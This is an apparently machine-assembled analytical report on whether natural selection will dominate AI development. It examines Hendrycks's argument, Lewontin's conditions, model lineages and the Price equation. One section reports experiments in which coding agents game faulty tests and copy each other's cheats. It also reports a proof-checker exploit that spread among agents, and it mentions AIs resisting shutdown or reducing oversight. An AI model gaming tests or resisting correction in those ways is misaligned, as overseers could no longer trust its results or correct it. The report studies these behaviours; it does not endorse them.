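# Whether selection in AI development is strong enough for evolutionary dynamics to dominate

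## The claim, and what must be checked to judge it

In natural selection, some variants in a population leave more descendants or copies than others, so their traits become more common. Biologists developed the theory to explain living things, but it does not require genes or cells, and researchers now debate whether it applies to artificial intelligence. AI systems vary, new ones take a great deal from old ones, and some spread widely while others disappear. If this amounts to evolution, it could, without any developer intending it, produce a population of AI systems that are good at spreading, taking over work from people and staying switched on, whether or not people benefit.

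In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gave the best-known version of this worry. He argued that competition between companies and between states will decide which AI systems survive, and that the survivors will tend to act against human interests. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree. They argue that because people design AI systems and choose which ones to keep, the better comparison is with the breeding of domestic animals, which has often made the animals tamer.

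In 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher joined the debate, closer to Hendrycks's side. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. Everyone in this exchange accepts that AI systems reproducing and competing on their own would be a grave danger. They disagree about how close that is and how much human control protects us in the meantime. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of very complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour and may miss a rare catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this carries some risk but points out that dog breeders worked that way for millennia without knowing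 any genetics.

### Fitness, Lewontin's conditions and two kinds of selection

A variant's fitness is how fast it spreads compared with its rivals. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes experiments in which RNA molecules copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original roughly four to one after about eight minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage. Fitness therefore depends on the environment, and a change of environment can create or remove a difference in fitness between variants.

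An AI system's fitness is how much people or other programs run, copy, imitate or build on it. If two freely downloadable models are released in the same week, the one that more developers adapt for their own products is fitter, even if the other does better on tests.

Lewontin also supplied the usual test of whether a population evolves by natural selection at all. It has three conditions:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
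- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents. (Lewontin's 1970 wording is narrower, and asks that fitness itself be heritable.)
- Differences in fitness: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.

Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic meet all three. Some cells resist the drug better than others, they pass the resistance to their daughter cells, and the resistant cells are more likely to survive. A market for chatbots can meet them too, if some chatbots flatter their users more than others, each developer builds its next version from the last, and users gradually switch to the ones that flatter more. Flattery then becomes more common, even if no developer wanted that.

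The conditions are deliberately general. Lewontin specifies no mechanism of inheritance and says that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. Resources do not have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria growing in unlimited broth undergo natural selection if they divide at different speeds. Hendrycks, who calls the second condition "retention", likewise requires only some similarity between one version and the next, so a model that engineers train from scratch counts as a descendant if they reuse an earlier model's architecture or data.

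A technical appendix to his paper adopts a stricter version from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who critically reviews the standard formulations in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). In this version, the trait must correlate with success in spreading and help cause it. If a model sells because its maker has the largest sales force, and it also happens to write in short paragraphs, then short paragraphs will become more common without having been selected for. With AI products, it will often be hard to tell which traits caused the success, because a successful model differs from its rivals in hundreds of ways.

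Judging the claim also requires checking who or what does the selecting. In blind natural selection, no one with foresight chooses which variants reproduce. At the edge of a desert, for example, the plants that hold water best leave the most seed. An AI equivalent would be programs that copied themselves from server to server, with the copies that administrators failed to find producing the next generation. In artificial selection, people choose the variants, as when dog breeders kill aggressive animals or keep them from mating, or when an AI laboratory trains several versions of a model and releases the one its testers prefer. A population is domesticated when people control which variants reproduce, but that does not make it safe. Boudry, writing for Human Progress, notes that people bred pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression towards other animals. Much AI development falls between the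 two kinds of selection. A person who picks a chatbot because it is quick and pleasant is making a choice, but without considering how it will affect the next generation of chatbots.

### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. So the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

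The first premise depends on competition. A company that lets AI agents do more of its work with less checking gets ahead of one that checks everything, so oversight gradually weakens. Hendrycks imagines one firm that tells its agents not to break the law and a less scrupulous firm that tells its agents not to get caught. The second firm's agents have all the options the first firm's agents have, plus a few more, so they will generally do better. He concludes that a careful developer cannot solve the problem alone, because others will build less careful systems that outcompete the careful ones. He allows one large exception, which is that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could remove the competition and therefore the selection.

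The second premise comes from biology. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs gets to mate with their mother sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last. Animals also evolve to cooperate with relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and with partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks argues that neither mechanism would protect people, because an AI has little information in common with humans and a sufficiently advanced one would eventually need nothing they could offer in return.

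If selection *may* dominate, it follows only that AIs may turn out selfish. Concluding that they probably will requires a further argument that high selection pressure is likely, not just possible. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2024), a set of lecture slides with the same title as the paper, makes an even stronger headline claim that advanced AIs "will be selfish" because natural selection "will dominate". The premise on the next slide, however, still reads "may be".

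The term "natural selection" poses a more serious difficulty. Hendrycks declines to separate natural from artificial selection because he thinks competition compels the people nominally in charge. He counts selecting an AI to make it more competitive as natural selection, and concludes that nearly all industrial AI development works this way. Under that usage the first premise is close to true by definition, but the second must then hold for selection by developers and customers, and lions are weak evidence about what those people will choose. If natural selection instead means only blind selection, biology strongly supports the second premise, but the first is in doubt. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of conflating different definitions, and on this point they seem to be right. The argument can still succeed, but only if competition leaves developers so little choice that their selection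 works much as blind selection would, which is an empirical claim about the AI industry.

Hendrycks's argument does not depend on instrumental convergence, the more familiar argument for dangerous AI. That argument holds that a capable system will seek to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, which Boudry quotes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Instrumental convergence concerns how a single system reasons from its goals, whereas Hendrycks's argument concerns populations and could be true even if no AI ever reasoned about its own survival. Equally, showing that evolution plays a small part in AI development would not weaken the case for instrumental convergence.

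### "Selfish" without a motive

In the evolutionary sense, a trait or behaviour is selfish if it tends to spread its carrier's information at the expense of others, whatever the carrier's motives. One of Hendrycks's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has no harmful intent but makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both and become the fluke's next host.

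This definition covers a wide range of AI behavior. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job has often behaved selfishly in Hendrycks's terms, even if it has no idea what a person is. The same is true of an AI that helps engineers build better models that are harder to understand, since this reduces human oversight of how they work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, repeats that example. The appendix to Hendrycks's paper adds systems that beg their users not to turn them off and products that make people dependent on them. It also counts as selfish any AI that is generous to other AIs but not to people, just as a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish at the level of the information it shares with its hive.

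Hendrycks says that selfishness in this sense does not entail seeking power or preserving oneself, because either can lower fitness. An agent might spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or by sacrificing itself for similar agents.

This makes the conclusion easier to establish and also less alarming than it sounds. If software that replaces a payroll department counts as selfish, then selfish AI has existed for decades. Catastrophe requires more: agents that deceive people, resist correction or accumulate power. Hendrycks soon moves towards this stronger sense in his introduction, where he explains "selfish" as having "no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a claim about motives. Evidence that AI displaces workers supports the claim about behaviour, but it is very weak evidence about motives.

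### Why meeting the conditions settles little

In his concluding section, Hendrycks takes it as settled that natural selection will act on AIs, because evolution by natural selection is "assured given basic conditions" and AI development meets them. The open question for him is how intense the selection will be. By intensity he means roughly how fast AIs adapt, how many different ones there are and how hard their makers compete. His slides describe this as an advantage over other arguments for AI risk, since it makes the risk "a question of degree". He adds that anyone who thinks natural selection is negligible must show either that it will not occur or that its intensity will be low.

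The first half of this is fair, since AI development does appear to meet Lewontin's conditions in their minimal form. The trouble is that many other things meet them too. Hendrycks's own extended example is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator could show only simple pages. Later ones added tabs, video and pop-up blockers, users moved to the browsers that had them, and the rest died out. Internet Explorer lasted for years because Microsoft's monopoly protected it, then fell behind as web technology moved on, and its successor Edge runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Variation, inheritance and differences in fitness all operated quickly in this case, and the result was better browsers.

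A table in the same paper lists ten kinds of thing that evolve in this sense, including scientific theories, musical genres, legal systems and car designs. Hendrycks does not claim that all of them are threats. He notes that car designs are not agents and that political parties cannot exist without people. So on his account, the danger of AI comes from features beyond Lewontin's conditions: AI systems act for themselves, could do without people, and compete with people directly.

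Dogs are an example of the same point from within biology. They vary, they inherit traits, and some have far more puppies than others, yet they have mostly become animals that get along with people, because people decided for thousands of years which dogs would breed. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter, observes that Lewontin's summary is best read as a conditional statement that a population will change if the three conditions hold. We can't infer from this how fast or in what direction the population will change, or whether some other force will cancel the effect.

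Other forces can cancel the effect of selection. Lewontin describes a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that affects particles inside the cell, probably mitochondria. The mutant particles suppress the normal ones and multiply at their expense, but a fungus with only mutant particles dies, so both kinds persist. Selection inside the cell is strong, yet it does not determine what the fungus becomes. Similarly, selection in an AI market could continually favor an unwelcome trait while recalls, regulation or retraining kept it in check.

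Most of the ideas in this dispute are older than computers. In June 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler proposed in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He predicted that machines would one day rule, but that until they grew reproductive organs of their own they would depend on people "for even the continuance of their species". Richard Dawkins later extended evolution to culture with the "meme", an idea or habit that spreads from person to person and is analogous to a gene.

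### The checks, in order

Since the minimal conditions are so easy to meet, the dispute turns on the following questions:

1. What does one AI system pass on to the next? Selection can accumulate only what persists, and developers may carry over weights, code, data, or merely an idea borrowed from a competitor.
2. How strong is the selection? This is the question that Hendrycks himself leaves open.
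3. How much of the change is design? Engineers make new versions on purpose to be better. The more of the change they produce directly, the less is left for differences in spread to explain.
4. Who does the selecting, and does competition override their wishes? Both the domestication reply and Hendrycks's answer to it stand or fall here.
5. Does development select for replacing people? Hendrycks reads automation as a sign that it does.
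6. Do systems that get themselves kept or copied gain an advantage by it? An AI could spread because it is useful, or because it is hard to remove or easy to become attached to, and only the first is plainly good for its users.
7. Can AI reproduce without human decisions? This was Butler's reservation in 1863, and a population that could do so might go feral, that is, regain control of its own reproduction.

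The answers need to be considered together. Strong selection is little cause for alarm if careful people control it and want harmless systems, but even weak selection could matter a great deal among AI systems that copied themselves without permission thousands of times a day.

The word "dominate" also needs a definition, and Hendrycks's paper never gives one. Within weeks of its release, the economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), asking why so extreme a conclusion rested on verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models. Rana and Singh pointed to the same gap in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), objecting that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until it has measurable thresholds. A usable definition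 has to come from measuring selection, which means finding how much of the change in the AI population happens because some variants spread more than others, and how much happens for all other reasons.

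## What is copied and what is inherited

To measure selection, we must first specify the population it acts on, and "AI" could mean at least five different populations. A laboratory takes months to replace its main model, whereas a trick can pass between running programs in minutes. AI is spreading in both cases, but we can infer very little about the strength of selection in one from an estimate for the other.

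### Five candidate populations

The most literal candidate is the population of trained models. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly. Developers can also train a model a little further on new data, which is called fine-tuning, and publish the result as a new model. Müller and colleagues seem to have this population in mind when they propose treating model variants "as genetic material".

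When a laboratory trains a model from scratch, it reuses the architecture, the training methods and much of the data from older models, but none of their weights. It isn't obvious that this is descent, but philosophers of biology have argued about a similar case. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discuss an imaginary couple who have both their genomes read. A computer mixes the two sequences as sperm and egg would, and a laboratory builds the child's DNA from the result, so no DNA passes physically from parent to child. Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose book Dennett was reviewing, accepted that the child would still be theirs, because what matters is "the re-creation of structure in a new generation". By that standard, a model trained on an older model's data or outputs can be the older model's offspring.

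Resemblance alone does not prove descent, though. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* warns against assuming that people copy a tradition faithfully just because it lasts. Two laboratories might build similar models because they buy the same chips and train on the same web pages, without either inheriting anything from the other.

A third candidate is agent software. An AI agent is a model plus a program that gives it tools and instructions. People copy these programs and edit the instructions (the prompt) without changing the model's weights. An experimental system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, automates the editing. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests that version on coding tasks chosen by the system's designers.

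Behaviours can also pass between running agents if one agent reads another's work and copies the behaviour, without any change to the weights or software.

Companies are the oddest candidate. They vary in strategy and in how carefully they check their products, and people who leave one firm to found another take habits with them. But a successful company mostly grows and only occasionally produces others. Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies, which also grow without clearly reproducing, as marginal cases of natural selection, and AI companies are probably marginal cases too.

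The generation lengths in this table are rough estimates.

| Population | What varies | What carries over | What counts as a birth | Length of a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Skills, style, what the model refuses to do | The parent's weights, partly changed | Someone releases a fine-tuned version | Days to months |
| Training recipes and data | Architecture, methods, mix of data | Code, datasets, know-how | A laboratory trains a new model | Months to a year or more |
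| Agent software and prompts | Tools, instructions, memory | Code and text | A person or program saves an edited copy | Minutes to weeks |
| Behaviours among running agents | Ways of doing a task | The method, often in new code | Another agent adopts the behaviour | Minutes |
| Companies | Strategy, products, safety practices | Staff, routines, code | Rarely clear; sometimes former staff found a firm | Years |

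### Paradigm cases and marginal cases

Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and treats some as much more Darwinian than others. O'Connor's (2012) review of the book lists five dimensions on which they differ: how faithfully traits pass on, how much variation there is, how strongly individuals compete, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how much success depends on an individual's own features. Populations that score high, called paradigm cases, can evolve new and useful structures. In marginal cases, something like natural selection occurs but produces few such structures.

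Three of these dimensions matter most for AI, and Dennett and colleagues explain that a low score on each causes a different problem. If copying is unfaithful, improvements are lost faster than they accumulate. If success has little to do with a variant's own features, as when lightning kills one tree and spares another, the population merely drifts. Smoothness describes a landscape of all possible designs, in which height represents fitness. If the landscape is smooth, a small change in design makes a small difference to fitness and a population can climb step by step, but on a rugged landscape it gets stuck on a low peak.

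Weights are copied almost too accurately for evolution, which needs copying to be accurate but imperfect. A duplicated file adds no variation, and Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal for this reason. They also complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether AI's "mutations" would come from copying errors or from designers. For weights, it now seems fairly clear that developers supply the variation by fine-tuning and that copying errors add almost none. Fidelity is harder to judge for recipes, since a laboratory can keep its dataset and change everything else.

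Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so the fitness landscape within one model family is probably fairly smooth. A new recipe can be a much larger jump. Boudry and Friederich treat such jumps as a departure from paradigm Darwinian evolution, which proceeds mostly by small variations. Their description fits recipes well but not fine-tuned models.

How much a model's success depends on its own features varies widely. Developers can try two small downloadable models side by side and keep the better one. But a model that comes as the default on a popular phone will run constantly regardless of how good it is, and a company with rich backers can survive a bad product.

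These placements are rough, and O'Connor doubts that anyone could make them precise. She imagines one population whose fitness landscape is moderately smooth throughout and another whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. The two landscapes could have the same average smoothness, yet the populations could evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith responds to such worries by giving up precision, perhaps using only the scores "high" and "low", and calling the scheme a heuristic.

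His idea of "de-Darwinizing" is also relevant to AI. The cells of an animal's body descend from single-celled organisms that competed with one another. Now, whether a cell contributes to the next generation depends mainly on whether it happens to belong to the line that produces eggs or sperm, and hardly at all on its own merits. The cells have largely stopped competing, except in cancer. Agents running inside a company's systems are like body cells because the operator decides how many copies to launch, and all the copies have the same weights. So a million running copies of a model need not amount to a large evolving population.

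### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of downloadable models. They drew family trees by linking derived models to the parents listed in their records. One tree begins with a version of IBM's Granite language model and contains 146 descendants over five generations. The original had 18 children, only two of which had children of their own.

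Some lines of models on the platform run to nearly 40 generations, but these long lines seem to account for little of the use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 7% of downloads to models with two or more series of derivations.

To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata (tags for its licence, languages, task and so on) as its DNA. They counted how often each term appeared, gave extra weight to rare terms, and scored how closely the resulting profiles of two models matched. Two other measures gave the same broad pattern, as did a comparison of model cards, the documents that describe each model. This part of the study covered only fine-tuned models and left out merges, which combine two or more parents and which they compare to sexual reproduction.

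Members of the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and siblings generally resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten of them at random. Each child then differs from the parent in ten traits, but two siblings differ from each other in nearly 20. Siblings can be closer to each other than to the parent only if they change in similar ways. If both changed the same ten traits in the same way, for example, they would be identical to each other but still differ from the parent in ten traits.

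The individual traits also changed quickly and mostly in one direction. A child had a different licence from its parent in about 15% of 320,065 cases, and a different task in 23%. The researchers could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went forwards. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Models that listed many languages had children that listed only English. A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's.

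This is good evidence that open models form lineages with recognisable family traits, but weaker evidence of what the models themselves inherit. A licence tag can change without any change in the model's behaviour. Siblings may also look alike because their developers used the same fine-tuning software, which fills in much of the documentation. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The trees are also incomplete because they depend on what uploaders chose to record, and two sizes of the same company's model can count as unrelated.

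Laufer and colleagues attribute the trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English. But they measured changes between parent and child models, which doesn't show that some variants had more offspring than others. If every developer who fine-tuned a multilingual model kept only English, the population would shift towards English even if every model had the same number of children.

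### Cheating that spreads between agents

Horizontal transmission, the passing of a trait between contemporaries, is easiest to study when the weights cannot change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments of this kind with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required the agent to report any task it could not complete. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct program and failing or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat, for example by writing a program that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

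Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

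Agents passed on the method of cheating, and in the first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Some versions of the cheat spread better than others. Agents copied cheats that other agents had written in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats that the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84. The cheats therefore had variation, inheritance and differences in fitness without any change to a model.

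However, how often agents copied a cheat depended heavily on information other than the cheat itself. With identical code in the record, copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. On Godfrey-Smith's dimensions, this population scores high on how faithfully the method is copied, but only middling on how much a variant's success depends on its own features.

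Some of the cheating involved no copying. Single agents that saw no cheat still cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Team agents that had an empty record and were not told this cheated in 4 of 68. In another comparison, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. These agents reached the same answer because they were in the same situation, so their cheats count as separate inventions.

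Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is less reliable than the ones above because Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours after the first round. A problem that was easy to cheat on would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours.

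The behaviour did not last well. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, against 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Selection can do little to accumulate changes in a trait that disappears at the end of each task. The trait could persist if a shared memory or a later model's training data preserved it, and Vaid treats the lasting effects of that as an open problem.

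In most of these experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026 in which one of 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures found a hole in the proof checker by itself. Fake solutions spread through a shared library and covered all the remaining open problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints without prompting from people.

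### Tangled lineages, and the reply from bacteria

Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing on this scale weakens natural selection. In paradigm cases of natural selection, an organism inherits from a small number of parents, and its lineage stays separate from others. AI developers take ideas from competitors and from old projects, so lineages mix and selection "loses traction".

But bacteria also pass DNA to other bacteria that are not their offspring, a process that *Bacterial computing* contrasts with the vertical inheritance that most evolutionary algorithms imitate. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that such transfer is pervasive in bacteria. Yet bacteria evolve very effectively, as their resistance to drugs shows.

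Simulations give the reply modest support. In *Guided evolution of in silico microbial populations in complex environments*, simulated microbes that had first evolved in one simple environment took an average of 1,907 rounds to adapt to a harder one. A mixed population, drawn from two simple environments and able to exchange genes, took 1,805. The difference is small, and some of it may be due to the mixing rather than the gene exchange, but gene exchange did not prevent adaptation.

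Who is right depends on whether the unit of selection is a whole lineage or the pieces that lineages exchange. Borrowing weakens selection among lineages but can strengthen it among the pieces. For example, when a resistance gene moves between species of bacteria, the species' family tree becomes a worse guide to which ones are resistant, but the gene spreads faster.

A toy calculation illustrates the first effect. Suppose one laboratory gains a point on its rival with each release, and the rival then copies half of whatever gap exists. The lead after copying settles at one point. If the rival copies only a tenth of the gap, the lead climbs towards nine points. In general, the lead approaches s(1 − m)/m, where s is the gain per release and m is the share of the gap that the rival copies. Both laboratories keep improving, but copying limits the gap between them, which is one reason to expect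 weak selection among AI companies.

The objection is fairly strong against the claim that whole models or companies evolve by natural selection, but weak against the claim that techniques and behaviours do. This is still a problem for Hendrycks, whose argument requires selfish traits to accumulate. A technique that makes training cheaper can spread to every laboratory without spreading any other trait of the model in which it first appeared. A tendency to resist correction would spread in the same way only if developers wanted it, failed to notice it, or could not separate it from something they did want.

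The comparison with bacteria also has limits. A bacterium inherits nearly everything from its parent cell and gains only a little through gene exchange, while a laboratory can replace most of a model's recipe at once. Engineers also choose what to borrow because they expect it to work, which bacteria cannot do. The South African technology site Stuff reports a suggestion by Müller and colleagues that a language model could predict what it needs in order to replicate and survive, then find and add code that does it. This would be faster than waiting for a useful random mutation, but it would not fit the usual idea of blind evolution, because the program would be improving itself on purpose.

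*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that we can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to cover a cultural process, so the better test is whether the description is useful. It looks useful for a cheat that passes from agent to agent. It is less obviously useful for one laboratory's successive flagship models, where asking the engineers what they changed and why would probably explain more.

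### Fast generations, high stakes

Hendrycks argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not the amount of time. He writes that several AI generations might fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. In the same scenario, AIs make strategic decisions for companies and become embedded in power grids and financial systems. The argument works only if the AIs with fast generations are also the ones with power, or if they change or harm the ones with power.

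At present, the two groups are mostly different. If a behaviour passes between agents every five minutes, it can go through about 105,000 generations in a year. A laboratory that replaces its main model every six months gets through two. The following argument therefore fails:

1. AI generations take minutes.
2. Many generations of natural selection produce selfishness.
3. AI will run power grids.
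4. So the AI that runs power grids will soon be selfish.

The first premise is true of behaviours and perhaps of agent software. The third is about models that people choose, test and replace on a much slower schedule. Each premise may be true of something, but no single population satisfies them all.

Hendrycks's own version is more careful than this, since he places the fast generations in a hypothetical story where AIs have taken over the development of other AIs. In that case one population could be both fast and powerful. But the argument then depends on AIs taking over development, and the speed at which programs can be copied today is no evidence that they will.

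A fast-evolving population can still affect a slow-evolving one. Gut bacteria evolve within days, and although this is no evidence of how quickly people evolve, a resistant strain can kill its host. Something similar could happen if behaviours that spread among agents entered the next model's training data, or if quickly evolving software controlled something important. Each route needs its own evidence. People who study human culture also have to distinguish between levels. In *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, his summary of a 2014 meeting, Godfrey-Smith separates finer from coarser descriptions of a culture before discussing how it changes, and he starts with individual psychology and contact between people.

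Critics can make the opposite mistake. Boudry and Friederich observe that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. That is true of the weights, but it doesn't reduce the concern about what agents running on those weights pick up from one another.

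## How strong the selection is

A trait can become more common among AI systems because systems with it spread faster, or because developers build it into the next versions. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these two causes. It works for any of the candidate populations, from trained weights to behaviours passing between agents, as long as we can say which later members descend from which earlier ones.

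### The Price equation

Take a population of several variants. Let q be a variant's share of the population, f its fitness, and z its score on whatever trait we want to follow. One generation later, the variant's descendants make up a share q′ of the population:

q′ = q × f / (mean f)

A variant with average fitness keeps its share, and one with twice the average fitness doubles its share. Descendants may also score differently from their parents, so let d be the average difference in score between a variant's descendants and the variant itself.

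The old average of the trait is the sum of q × z over all the variants, and the new average is the sum of q′ × (z + d). Subtracting the old average from the new one and collecting terms gives:

change in the average = sum of (q′ − q) × z + sum of q′ × d

The sum containing q′ − q depends on how the shares have changed. It equals the covariance of relative fitness with the trait, which is positive when fitter variants tend to score higher and negative when they tend to score lower. The other sum is the average change between parent and offspring, weighted by reproduction, so a variant with many descendants counts for more. In the usual notation, with a bar for an average and E for an average over the parents:

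Δz̄ = Cov(f / f̄, z) + E[(f / f̄) × d]

In the Price equation, the covariance is the selection term and the rest is the transmission term. Frank (2012) gives this derivation in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* and stresses that the transmission term includes everything other than selection, even a lightning strike. For AI, it would include retraining, new data, bug fixes and ideas taken from rivals.

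Some biologists dismiss the equation because it is true of every population. Frank quotes critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts that the equation is a tautology, but argues that restating a quantity can reveal things about it that were hard to see.

Hendrycks writes that the Price equation formally justifies Lewontin's conditions. But the equation holds just as well when the selection term is zero, so it is no evidence that selection among AIs is strong. It also can't forecast anything by itself, because fitnesses may change from year to year. At Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen asked Hendrycks for a model that included people's tendency to reproduce the AIs that please them. Such a model would explain what determines fitness, f, which the Price equation does not.

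### When selection dominates

The equation can divide a change that has already happened into a selection term and a transmission term, which gives "dominate" a usable meaning. This report proposes that selection dominates the change in a trait over a given period if the selection term is larger than the transmission term in absolute value. This definition does not come from anyone in the dispute. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), a paper on the evolution of consciousness, makes a similar comparison. It takes the ratio of the two terms and treats selection as overwhelmed when transmission is many times larger.

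Suppose three AI agents compete to do the same office task, and the trait of interest is how much of it each one does without human help.

| Agent | Share of the market now | Part of the task done alone | Fitness | Share next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The average fitness is 1.0. The average fraction of the task done alone starts at 0.41, and the change in market shares raises it to 0.47, so selection contributes 0.06.

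Suppose developers also redesign the agents between generations, and each new version does 0.15 more of the task alone than its parent. The average rises by 0.21, of which selection supplies 0.06, or a little under a third. If the redesign instead removes 0.10, perhaps because a regulator requires more human checks, the average falls from 0.41 to 0.37 even though selection still adds 0.06. Transmission dominates in both cases, but selection would dominate if redesign added only 0.02.

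Selection alone can also raise average fitness only so far. If the three fitnesses stayed the same and nobody redesigned anything, the average would reach about 0.71 after five generations and 0.79 after ten, but it could never pass 0.8, because no agent scores higher than that. Redesign alone, adding 0.15 a generation, would raise the average past 0.8 in three generations.

The division is more ambiguous when success and redesign go together. Suppose only C's developer can afford to improve its agent, and adds 0.15. C will have 0.3 of the next market, so the transmission term is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, and selection supplies 57% of the change. But we could instead multiply the improvement by C's old share of 0.2, which gives 0.03, and attribute the rest of the change, 71%, to selection. Frank agrees that the change can be divided in other ways, though he finds it hard to think of one that describes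 selection better than Price's. Anyone who estimates selection's share should therefore state how they divided the change, especially in an industry where revenue from one model pays for the next.

A larger ambiguity comes from selection inside companies. Frank explains that the Price equation can be applied again within its transmission term when groups contain smaller groups. In the example, each company might have trained several prototypes and released the most independent one. If choosing among prototypes produced 0.10 of the 0.15 attributed to transmission, then selection at the two levels together accounts for 0.16 of the 0.21. Selection then dominates if the population includes prototypes, but transmission still dominates if it includes only released agents, and both descriptions are correct. Released agents matter more for Hendrycks's argument, because a company's staff choose among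 the prototypes and could choose differently.

### Hendrycks's three sources of intensity

Hendrycks expects evolutionary pressure to be intense if AIs adapt rapidly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is fierce. In his lecture slides, however, he says that intensity depends on competition and variation, and treats the rate of adaptation separately. The slides' version seems right, because fast change is not the same as strong selection.

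If everything in the AI industry happened twice as fast, both terms of the Price equation would double per year and their ratio would stay the same. Speed helps selection dominate only if variants become more or less common faster while redesign stays slow, but in AI much of the speed comes from redesign.

Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* to show that learning can even weaken selection. In the model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any given generation. A population grows fastest when the share choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds. When the odds change, most individuals still behave in ways that suited the old odds, but a few already suit the new ones.

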